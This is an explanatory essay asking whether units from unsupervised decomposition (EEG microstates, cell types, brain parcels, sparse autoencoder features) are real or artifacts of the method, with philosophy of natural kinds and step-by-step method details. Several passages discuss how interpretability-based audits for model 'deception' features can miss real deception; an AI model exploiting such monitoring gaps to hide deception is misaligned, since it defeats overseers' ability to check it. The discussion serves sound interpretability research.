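# Are the units found by unsupervised decomposition real, or made by the method? Brain states, cell types, brain parcels and neural-network features

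## What it would mean for a discovered unit to be real

Unsupervised decomposition splits data into parts, called units, using a mathematical criterion and no labels for what the units should be. Scientists use it to look for states in brain recordings, types among cells, areas of the cortex and concepts inside artificial neural networks. People disagree about whether these units exist in the brain, the tissue or the network, or the method made them.

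Doubt about whether units are real arises because a method can return groups that fit the data well and recur across samples even when the data contain no groups. For example, k-means is a standard clustering method that places a chosen number of centres so that each point lies close to one. If an analyst runs it with four centres on points scattered evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gaps, it returns the quarters of the line, with centres at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Replacing every point by its centre keeps 15/16 of the variance, about 94%. A fresh sample or another random starting point gives almost the same quarters. If the analyst had chosen five centres, k-means would have returned fifths.

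### Four disputes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. EEG microstates are usually described as a few scalp voltage patterns that each last roughly a tenth of a second before another replaces them. Researchers often use four, labelled A to D, and psychiatric studies compare how long each pattern lasts and how often it appears in patients and in healthy people. A difference between the groups suggests a disturbed brain process if the patterns are states of the brain. If clustering has instead divided a continuously changing voltage field into four, the difference still describes the patients' EEG, but there is no separate brain state to look for.

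A transcriptomic type is a group of cells that cluster together because they express similar genes. *Perspectives on defining cell types in the brain* (Mukamel and Ngai, 2019) cites a count of 133 types in just two regions of the mouse neocortex. Laboratories use such types to breed mice in which they can record from or switch off one kind of neuron, and large consortia are using them to build a census of the whole brain. The census can give a definite count only if the types do not depend on where the analyst stopped splitting clusters.

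In brain imaging, a parcel is a patch of brain that researchers treat as one functional area because activity is similar throughout it. Researchers average the signal within each parcel, which reduces a scan from many thousands of measurement points to a few hundred averages, and then build networks from these averages. If a boundary is in the wrong place, signals from two areas are mixed, and every later calculation uses the mixed signal.

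The newest dispute concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations, the numbers passing through it, from a few active items in a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, consists of a direction in activation space and the inputs on which it is active. The best-known is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which Anthropic researchers manipulated to make a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge in its answers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Other features carry labels such as "deception", and people who audit models would like to rely on them. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned assessment of the evidence, rates the typical feature poorly and warns that features may be "properties of the dictionary rather than properties of the model". An auditor relying on such a dictionary could miss real deception,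 or find a "deception" feature that plays no part in deceiving anyone.

### Natural kinds

Philosophers discuss this question in terms of natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in the world and support predictions beyond the properties used to define them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts categories such as water, dogs and hurricanes with "things to take from one's home during a fire". Someone who learns that a thing is a dog can predict a good deal about it, but learning that it belongs on the fire list tells them nothing more. The quarters of the line are like the fire list, since a point's quarter gives only its rough location.

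Essentialists set the strictest standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership in a kind. Chemical elements are the standard example, since an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. For a cell type to have an essence, every member would have to express some combination of genes that no other cell expresses. Expression varies between cells and over time, so few types would meet this standard on their transcripts alone. An SAE feature meets it too easily, because activating dictionary item 4,012 is necessary and sufficient for being an input that activates item 4,012, which predicts nothing. A real essence would have to be something in the text or the network that a person could state without mentioning the SAE.

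Species and diseases do not have essences of this sort, and the most influential account of kinds in the life sciences does not require them. Boyd (1991) defended kinds that consist of clusters of properties, against the philosopher Ian Hacking's doubts that such loose groupings count as natural. In these kinds, which Boyd called homeostatic property clusters, the properties tend to occur together because a shared mechanism keeps them together, and a member may lack some of them. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies the idea to illness, with the underlying disease process explaining why symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and prognosis go together.

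Mukamel and Ngai's definition of a cell type comes very close to this, though they took it from the developmental biologist Conrad Waddington. They propose that a cell type is a self-stabilizing regulatory program. Certain proteins switch genes on and off, including each other's genes, and the resulting feedback returns the cell to its usual expression pattern after a disturbance. In one group of neurons in the medial habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, a single such protein, Brn3, both establishes and maintains the cells' identity. The expression of genes that respond to recent activity can vary without changing the type, so a cluster based only on those genes may just be a group of recently active cells. Mukamel and Ngai therefore call a type provisional if it is known only from molecular profiling, however tight the cluster, and verified if there is causal evidence about what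 stabilizes it.

For an SAE feature, Boyd's account would require something in the network's weights that makes several distinct properties occur together. A feature for a particular bridge might be active on the bridge's name in several languages and on descriptions that never name it, and increasing the feature's activation might make the model write about the bridge. The rival explanation is that the SAE has combined things that happen to occur together in the training text into one feature. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a feature active on the Golden Gate Bridge, on suspension bridges and on orange paint, which could be one concept or a loose family of associated words. Listing the inputs that activate the feature most strongly cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

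Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that the rule Boyd's account seems to offer for when to split or merge clusters cannot work without some convention. The rule is to split a cluster that turns out to have two mechanisms behind it and to merge clusters that share one. To apply it, people have to decide which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins. If two neurons maintain themselves by feedback loops that share four of their five regulators, whether that is one mechanism or two depends on how much detail the biologist cares about. Similarly, a network may compute something bridge-related in one layer and refine it in the next, and nothing in the weights marks where the first mechanism stops. The causal facts constrain every choice, so Craver's point does not make kinds arbitrary, but it does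 mean that finding a mechanism may not settle how many types there are.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, responds by dropping the mechanism and keeping what it was meant to provide, the cohesion of the cluster. This suits fields that can measure how firmly properties go together long before they know why. But Slater's stability, which belongs to properties in the world, is easy to confuse with the stability of a clustering run, which means that the run returns the same units again. The quarters of the line are stable only in this second sense.

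Dupré argues that many overlapping classifications can each follow real similarities, and that the choice among them depends on what people want to know. On this view, promiscuous realism, there need not be one right classification. Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, objected that the difficulties over biological species leave room for a single integrated conception of them. Dupré (1996) granted that biologists might yet converge on one, but thought the evidence against it was stronger than Wilson allowed, because biologists had so far failed to produce a privileged set of kinds.

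Cell types fit this picture fairly well. Some neuroscientists sort neurons by their connections, others by their job in a circuit, and different ways of sorting can disagree. For example, mature neurons that send their fibres to different places sometimes have indistinguishable transcriptomes. On Dupré's view, a transcriptomic type can be legitimate without matching the wiring, provided it follows some real similarity that matters to an inquiry. An SAE with one feature for dogs and a larger SAE with a feature for each breed could both be right in the same way. The view still excludes the quarters of the line, because any similarity among the points in one quarter holds equally across its border.

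### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than copying the data point by point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A statistician can nearly compute this criterion. Dennett was writing about beliefs, but his main example is a grid of 900 dots, printed as alternating black and white bars with random noise added. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule ("ten black, then ten white") with a list of exceptions.

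The saving shrinks as noise grows. Locating each exception takes about ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions saves bits only if there are fewer than about ninety. More efficient codes can save bits even with more exceptions. If noise flips a quarter of the dots at random, the information-theoretic minimum is about 730 bits plus the rule. Once each dot has an even chance of being flipped, describing the bars saves nothing, and the pattern is gone by this criterion. Martínez and a co-author at the University of Barcelona have since derived a more formal version of the criterion from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string.

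Two different patterns in the same data can both pass Dennett's test, which is whether someone can make money by betting on them. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found further order in what Jones calls noise, so he predicts better but works harder for each prediction. Both make money, and there may be no fact that makes one pattern the true one. Dennett says astrology fails the test because people have become rich by selling its patterns to others but not by betting on them.

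Another of Dennett's examples closely resembles the clustering puzzle. He starts with a grid in which black dots thin out gradually around five centres, with no edges. He then repeatedly places a small window on the grid at random and changes all the dots inside it to the majority colour, which produces sharp bars. Dennett calls their edges artifacts, and close inspection can tell them from the edges of printed bars because more of them are slightly out of place. He adds that it can still be rational to describe the data as bars. Clustering sharpens contrast in a similar way, since it has to assign every point between two centres to one or the other.

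By Dennett's criterion, cell types would be real if the type labels and average profiles, together with a list of deviations, gave a shorter description than the full table of gene counts. SAE features would be real if rebuilding activations from a few dictionary items saved more bits than it takes to store the dictionary. This criterion is easy to meet, since even cells spread along a smooth gradient in a space of thousands of genes would compress well under clustering, because neighbouring cells resemble one another. Comparing the units with the best rival description is more informative. If a gradient describes the cells in fewer bits than a list of types does, the types are the poorer pattern, though Dennett would not call them unreal.

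### Robustness

None of these accounts tells a researcher what to do on Monday morning. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, comes nearest. His test of whether something is real or an artifact is whether people can detect it by several independent means. The edges of a table are in the same place to the eye and to the hand, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. He describes the procedure in four steps:

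1. Examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring the thing.
2. Look for what stays the same across them.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

If each of *m* independent checks misses an artifact with probability *p*, all of them miss it with probability *pᵐ*. Three independent checks that each miss an artifact one time in five would all miss it less than one time in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.008). If the three checks share the flaw that makes them miss it, the probability stays at one in five.

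Shared flaws are hard to see, as an example from Wimsatt shows. Group selection is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms. Different biologists, some of them sympathetic to the idea, built twelve mathematical models of it, and nearly all implied that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found group selection strong enough to override selection on individuals. The models had agreed because they shared unrealistic assumptions. Wade found five, each of which weakened group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five.

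Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, and that such differences alone are not enough to warrant a robustness argument. Two SAEs trained from different seeds (random starting points) share the same activations, the pressure to keep few features active, and the assumption that a concept is a direction. If both find the same feature, the choice of seed did not produce it, but any of what they share still might have.

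Failure to find a unit can also mislead. Image processing that averaged many pictures of Mars to reduce noise also removed its moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each picture. The scientists knew that Deimos existed and adjusted the program until it reappeared. A brain parcel whose position varies slightly from person to person could disappear from a group average for the same reason, but nobody would know in advance that it was missing.

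An analyst can test whether a discovered unit is robust by changing one part of the procedure at a time, such as the seed, the people or cells sampled, the number of units, the algorithm or the task. Comparing the unit with measurements that were not used to find it, or intervening on the unit itself, is a better test. An analyst can also run the method on data built to contain no units, to estimate how often it produces convincing units when none exist. In general, agreement is stronger evidence when the check has less in common with the original analysis.

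### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls a unit real may mean that it reappears when the analysis is repeated with another seed, sample or subject. Reproducibility is the easiest claim to test but the weakest on its own, because even the quarters of the line satisfy it almost perfectly.

The claim may instead be that the unit is discrete, with few or no data points between it and its neighbours. Reproducible differences often occur without such a gap. Mukamel and Ngai mention neurons in the dorsal striatum that express the protein parvalbumin and appear to vary continuously in their gene expression, with a matching gradient in their electrical behaviour. The agreement between two kinds of measurement suggests that the gradient is real, but an analyst who divided it into types would have to choose where to put the borders. Laboratory processing can also create a gap, as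 when cells processed in two batches form two cleanly separate clusters.

A stronger claim is that the system uses the unit, meaning that what the cell, brain or network does next depends on it. Whether a unit is used has little to do with whether it is discrete. A thermostat responds to temperature, which varies continuously, while cells make no use of the gap between two laboratory batches. Evidence of use has to be causal, but even causal evidence can be insufficient. Mechanistic Validity points out that researchers typically steer a model by forcing a feature to five or ten times its usual activation, which doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary levels.

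The strongest claim is that the units are the only correct division, and it does not follow from the other three. Playing cards divide into four suits and also into thirteen ranks. Both divisions are reproducible and discrete, and many games depend on both. Mukamel and Ngai expect that some researchers will always lump cell types together and others will split them, each side with valid data.

Accounts of natural kinds differ largely in which of these claims they require. Essentialists require sharp membership and, usually, a single correct scheme. Boyd allows blurred boundaries but requires a causal basis, which is close to requiring that the system use the unit. Dupré does not require uniqueness, and Dennett requires only a description that saves effort and predicts. Much of the argument over microstates and SAE features arises because people offer or attack evidence for reproducibility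 as though it bore on uniqueness.

### Useful without being unique

A decomposition can be useful without being unique. This is a middle position between the view that the units are the system's true parts and the view that they are worthless. Jones takes it when he keeps betting with his simple pattern. So does a researcher who uses parcels only to make a scan manageable, or one who treats a transcriptomic type as a provisional label for grouping further measurements.

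Peng and colleagues have worked out the position most fully for SAEs, starting from two discouraging evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that a classifier using SAE features did no better than one using the language model's raw activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting them, and that both prompting and further training beat it at steering the model's output. Peng and colleagues observe that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept beforehand. An SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the activations it approximates, so SAEs should be expected to do worse on such tasks.

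They argue that SAEs do better when nobody knows the concept yet. In one study they describe, researchers wanted to learn what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe each one in words. Used as hypotheses, these descriptions gave more statistically significant results than hypotheses from prompting, topic models or word counts. Anyone can then test such a hypothesis without the feature by labelling headlines directly for the described concept, which will also show whether the feature was unreliable.

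Peng and colleagues concede that some researchers think the important problems are the ones with known concepts, and that others will find their division too neat. Their argument can also settle only so much about whether features are real, depending on what the researcher is studying. The headline study is about headlines, so it hardly matters whether the feature corresponds to anything inside the network. In their other main example, a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word. The conclusion that the model plans its rhymes is a claim about the model, so it needed the further intervention experiments that the researchers ran.

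The middle position also gives more support to claims that a concept is present than to claims that it is absent. A dictionary that is one of many possible ones can still turn up a concept worth checking, but it cannot show that a model lacks a concept, because another dictionary might have contained it. An auditor who wants to certify that a model has no representation of deception therefore needs a stronger claim than that the dictionary is useful.

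## How the four methods produce their units

Each method turns measurements into units in several steps, many of which require the analyst to choose a setting that the data do not determine. Some of these choices affect only details, but others fix a property of the units before the analysis begins. For example, k-means assigns every point to exactly one cluster, so when it splits the line from 0 to 1 into quarters, each point belongs to only one quarter. A property that the method imposes is not evidence about the brain, the tissue or the network, so anyone judging a unit needs to know which of its properties came from the data.

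### EEG microstates

An EEG recording from C electrodes gives C voltages at each instant, and together these form a map of the scalp. The analyst first filters the recording to a band of frequencies. Michel and Koenig (2017), in *EEG microstates as a tool for studying the temporal dynamics*, list studies that used bands from 2–20 Hz to 1–50 Hz. The next step is to calculate the global field power (GFP), which is the standard deviation of the voltages across the electrodes:

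GFP = √[ (1/C) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

Here xᵢ is the voltage at electrode i and x̄ is the average over all electrodes. Four electrodes at 3, 1, −1 and −3 microvolts have a GFP of √5, or about 2.2 microvolts. Reversing all four signs doesn't change the GFP.

GFP rises and falls many times a second, and analysts usually pass only the maps at its peaks to the clustering algorithm. Michel and Koenig's reason is that the signal stands out best from the noise at the peaks, while maps recorded as the field reverses are weak and noisy. But the algorithm gets no data from between the peaks, so it cannot show how the field changes from one pattern to another.

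The best-known algorithm is a modified k-means that Roberto Pascual-Marqui and colleagues introduced in 1995. Poulsen, Pedroni and colleagues (2018), in *Microstate EEGlab toolbox*, explain how it works:

1. Choose the number of maps, K, and take K recorded maps at random as starting prototypes.
2. Assign every recorded map x to the prototype aₖ that leaves the smallest remainder, d² = x·x − (x·aₖ)², where each prototype has length 1.
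3. Replace each prototype with the map that explains the most variance in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

In step 2, x·x is the squared strength of the recorded map and (x·aₖ)² is the part of it that the prototype reproduces. Squaring makes the sign irrelevant, so a map and its reverse go into the same cluster. This is justified because an oscillating group of neurons reverses the scalp field every half-cycle while the same neurons stay active. Ordinary k-means would put the two halves of the oscillation into different clusters. The analyst therefore decides whether a pattern and its reverse count as one state or two.

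Different random starts can give different maps, so the toolbox by default runs the algorithm ten times. The analyst can then keep the run with the highest global explained variance:

GEV = Σₙ (rₙ · GFPₙ)² / Σₙ GFPₙ²

Here rₙ is the correlation between the map at moment n and its prototype. Moments with a stronger field get more weight. Analysts commonly choose K by comparing several measures of fit and judging whether the maps seem physiologically plausible, so the choice depends partly on what they expect a brain state to look like.

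Once the clustering has produced a few maps, the analyst obtains microstates by fitting the maps back to the whole recording and labeling each moment with the map that correlates best with it. This step assumes that a single map defines the brain's global state at each moment and that whatever the map does not explain is noise, an assumption Michel and Koenig call crucial. Principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which some researchers apply to the same recordings, allow several patterns to be active at once.

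One argument they report for the assumption is that the brain has, by definition, one global state at a time, since a change in any part produces a new global state. This is true, but it does not establish that microstates exist, because it would also hold if the brain never returned to the same state. A sudden change of label also does not imply a sudden change in the brain. Suppose the field turns gradually from one prototype into another that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. Halfway there, the field has a correlation of about 0.87 with both, and the label switches at that point.

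Back-fitting leaves many very short segments, especially where the field is weak. One remedy is to subtract a bonus from d² for every nearby moment with the same label:

d² = x·x − (x·aₖ)² − λbₖ

Here bₖ is the number of moments with label k in a window around the current one. Pascual-Marqui and colleagues suggested λ = 5 and three moments on each side, so a label that all six neighbours share gets a bonus of 30. The toolbox also offers a blunter method, which relabels every segment shorter than a set minimum duration. With either method, the analyst's settings affect the durations that psychiatric studies compare. Some studies instead label only the GFP peaks and fill in the time between them. When Michel and Koenig wrote, nobody had systematically investigated how this affects comparisons between groups. In Poulsen and colleagues' experience, small changes to clustering settings sometimes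 alter the results substantially.

### Transcriptomic cell types

Neuroscientists once classified cortical neurons from samples of dozens or at most hundreds of cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing now measures the expression of thousands of genes in each of tens of thousands to millions of cells (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020, *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*). Laboratories differ in the details, but a typical analysis runs as follows.

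1. **Count the RNA.** The laboratory attaches a barcode to the RNA from each cell and counts the molecules from each gene. The analyst discards cells that look damaged or that may be two cells stuck together, corrects for differences in the total count per cell, and usually takes logarithms.
2. **Choose variable genes.** The analyst keeps the genes whose counts vary more than their average level would predict, often about 2,000 of them. A gene that only a very rare type expresses may not make the list.
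3. **Reduce the dimensions.** Principal component analysis replaces the chosen genes with a few dozen combinations that retain most of the variation. The analyst decides how many to keep.
4. **Build a neighbour graph.** The program links each cell to the k cells closest to it, with k often between 10 and 30. Every cell gets its links, even one that is far from all the others.
5. **Cluster the graph.** An algorithm looks for groups of cells with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
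6. **Merge similar clusters.** The analyst sets a minimum difference in gene expression and merges any two clusters that fall short of it.

Many programs carry out step 5 by searching for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum runs over all pairs of cells in the same group. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links cell i has, and m is the total number of links. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links the pair would have if the program had placed the links at random. The analyst sets γ, and a higher value gives more, smaller groups.

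A common merging rule finds the genes that differ between two clusters and adds up −log₁₀ p over those genes, where p is the p-value for each difference. If the total is below a threshold, the rule merges the clusters. This removes clusters that differ only by noise in a few genes. It also ensures that every pair of final types has marker genes that distinguish them, so finding these genes in the same data cannot show that the types are separate.

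The p-values in such a rule are also far too small, because the clustering has already sorted the cells by the genes that the test then compares. If 200 cells form one continuous group, with their expression of one gene following a single bell curve, and the clustering splits them at the middle, the two halves differ on average by 1.6 standard deviations. A t-test on them gives a t of about 19, where 2 would normally count as significant.

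Yuste and colleagues report that this kind of analysis finds about 100 types in each region of the cortex. They recommend arranging the types in a tree, with similar clusters on neighbouring branches. A program that keeps joining the two most similar clusters will make a tree from any set of clusters, so the tree shape is not a discovery, though the order of the branches could be. In the cortex, the first branches separate neurons from other cells and excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones. These two classes of neuron arise in different parts of the embryonic brain, and the clustering separated them without any information about where the cells came from.

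They also propose a probabilistic definition of a cell type as a region in the landscape of gene expression. No small set of genes is necessary and sufficient for membership, so it gives up the essentialist's standard. The definition suits borderline cells better than step 5, which gives every cell exactly one label.

### Brain parcels

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen, an indirect measure of neural activity. To find parcels, researchers usually scan people lying still without a task and group points on the cortex whose signals rise and fall together. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Individual-Specific Areal-Level Parcellations Improve Functional Connectivity Prediction of Behavior*, correlate the signal at each of 59,412 points on the cortical surface with the signals at 1,483 evenly spread reference points. They then set the top 10% of all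 the correlations in a scan to 1 and the rest to 0. Each point's row of ones and zeros is its connectivity profile.

The analyst has already made several decisions by this stage. Kong and colleagues used data that had been blurred to reduce noise, by 2 mm in one dataset and 6 mm in the other, which makes neighbouring points more alike before any grouping starts. They also removed the average signal of the whole brain. To save memory, they used only 1,483 reference points. This made little difference to the similarities between profiles, which had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all 59,412 points.

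There are three common ways to get from profiles to parcels:

- Clustering puts points with similar profiles into the same group, much as k-means does.
- Boundary detection compares each point's profile with those of its neighbours and marks the places where profiles change sharply. A program then grows parcels outward from the areas of little change until they meet. The analyst decides how sharp a change must be to count as a border.
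- Independent component analysis treats the scan as a sum of spatial maps, each with its own time course, and chooses maps that are statistically as independent as possible. The maps can overlap and can cover several distant areas, so the analyst has to apply a cut-off and separate the pieces to obtain parcels.

Profiles from one person are very noisy, and clustering them alone would give ragged parcels with many stray points. Researchers therefore add a smoothness constraint. In simplified form, the program looks for the labels that minimise

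Σₙ D(xₙ, μₗ₍ₙ₎) + V × (number of neighbouring pairs with different labels)

The first term measures how far each point's profile xₙ is from the typical profile μ of its parcel. The second adds a penalty V for each pair of neighbouring points that are in different parcels. If V is zero, the parcels depend only on the profiles. As V grows, small islands disappear and borders become shorter, regardless of the profiles.

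Even with smoothness, two distant patches can end up in one group, because distant parts of the cortex often have similar connections. Kong and colleagues had earlier used a model of this kind to find networks, and its groups spread over several lobes. To get parcels instead, they used the same model with one added constraint, which keeps each group in one place. The compactness of their parcels therefore comes from the model. Evidence that cortical areas are compact has to come from other sources, such as the invasive anatomical studies they cite in support of the constraint.

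Researchers disagree about whether every brain parcel must be one unbroken patch. Those who would allow separate pieces point to area 55b, which may consist of two nearby pieces in some people. Kong and colleagues built three versions of their parcellation method: one that requires unbroken patches, one that allows separate pieces close together, and one in between.

The number of parcels also came from outside the individual scans. Kong and colleagues started from a group map with 400 parcels, partly because earlier work suggested that the human cortex has 300 to 400 areas. The model then adjusts those parcels to each person. It assumes that a person's parcels are the same in every session, although the profiles may differ. This is sensible if parcels are lasting parts of the brain, but a map fitted to several sessions together therefore cannot show whether the borders moved between them.

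### Superposition and sparse coding

The SAE descends from work on vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns from which they could rebuild patches of natural photographs using only a few patterns at a time. The patterns that came out resembled the edges and stripes to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write this kind of problem, known as sparse coding, as

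minimise Σₓ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

Here x is a piece of data, the columns of D are the dictionary items, and z holds the amount of each. The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) grows with the number or size of the nonzero amounts, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The match with the visual cortex was impressive because the procedure used only photographs, not recordings from cells. This supports sparsity as an assumption about vision, but a language model's activations could be organised differently.

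Researchers applied the idea to language models because single neurons in them are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the concepts interfere.

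Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how superposition can fit three concepts into two dimensions. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the concept perfectly. If the first two concepts are present together, each at strength 1, their readings fall to ½. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is why researchers look for a sparse dictionary with more items than the network has neurons.

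Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even when it is absent. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a network with one neuron, either on or off, predicts the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the network's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in the first two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

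SAEs also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction and its strength to the distance along that direction. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Hindupur and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which a language model may arrange in a circle, so that no single direction represents the whole cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs with dictionary methods that treat concepts as points and rebuild each activation as a blend of a few nearby points.

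### Training a sparse autoencoder

Traditional sparse coding searches for the best z separately for each data point, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE instead learns an encoder that calculates z in one step. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because a powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

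Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained the SAEs that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). The decoder adds up the feature directions in proportion to the results:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

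x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the encoder's weights for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder, and b and bᵢ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The second term is the L1 penalty. It includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

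Before training, the analyst chooses where in the network to take activations, the size of the dictionary, and the value of λ. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They set λ to 5 and trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

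The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active feature and set weak ones to zero. If a feature of length 1 should have strength a, the strength f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. The penalty can also favour combined features. Suppose "the" and "physics" are two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "the in a physics text", pointing between them, incurs only about 1.4λ and reconstructs the activation equally well.

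Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, and acknowledged that the penalty might favour such features too strongly. But they thought the language model probably represented some of these combinations of word and context. A model that only added a prediction for "the" to a prediction for physics would predict less precisely which nouns follow "the" in a physics text. We can't tell from the reconstruction error which explanation is right, because both descriptions fit.

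Later designs avoid the shrinkage by changing how the SAE decides which features are active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each token and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold θ for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and lower values become zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. Because that number jumps as a threshold moves, it has no slope for training to follow, so training uses an estimate of how the average loss changes with the threshold. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets the total number of active features for a batch of tokens, so that complex tokens can have more active features than simple ones.

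The following example has four features and a batch of two tokens. The encoder's values before the activation rule are 5, 2, 0.4 and −1 for the first token, and 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −2 for the second.

| Design | Setting | Active on first token | Active on second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 5, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK | k = 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| BatchTopK | average of 1 per token | 5, 2 | none |
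| JumpReLU | every θ = 1 | 5, 2 | 1.5 |

The rules therefore identify different features as present even when the encoder is the same. In practice the encoders also differ, because each rule changes what training rewards. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each design suits concepts arranged in a particular way. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical model implicit in BatchTopK and finds that it also treats the features of different tokens as independent, although neighbouring words usually share a topic.

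Good reconstruction does not prove that any of these designs has found good features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure, since it would contain a separate item for every possible activation. The score also depends on what the reconstruction is compared with. They put the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE back into GPT-4 and found that it preserved 98.2% of the model's performance at predicting text, compared with setting the activations to zero. But the result was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

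### Automatic labelling

Training produces numbered features without names. Since nobody can read examples for millions of them, researchers have a language model write the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for an explanation. It then tested the explanation on 100 other examples, half of which activated the feature. In one test, the model had to judge from the explanation whether a sentence would activate the feature, and in the other, whether highlighted words would. Labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

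Bricken and colleagues also tested labels against a feature's effect on the output. They gave a language model the label and asked whether the feature should make a particular next token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is harder to pass by accident because the label came from the text that activates the feature, not from the feature's effect on the output. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed five ways of scoring labels that need less computation. One of them scores explanations of what happens when researchers change the feature. These explanations can account for some features that labels based on activating text miss.

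The analyst's choice of examples affects the label. Strong examples are the easiest to describe, but they may not be typical. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of several features. The strongest almost always matched the label, while weaker ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears.

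A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" received a high score. If the inactive test examples are random text, few of them contain "stop", so the test rarely catches the mistake. Similar examples, such as "bus stop", would catch it. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations and test them repeatedly on the SAE, which also helps with features that have more than one meaning. Without such tests, a label is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning, because a language model asked what 40 passages have in common will nearly always give an answer.

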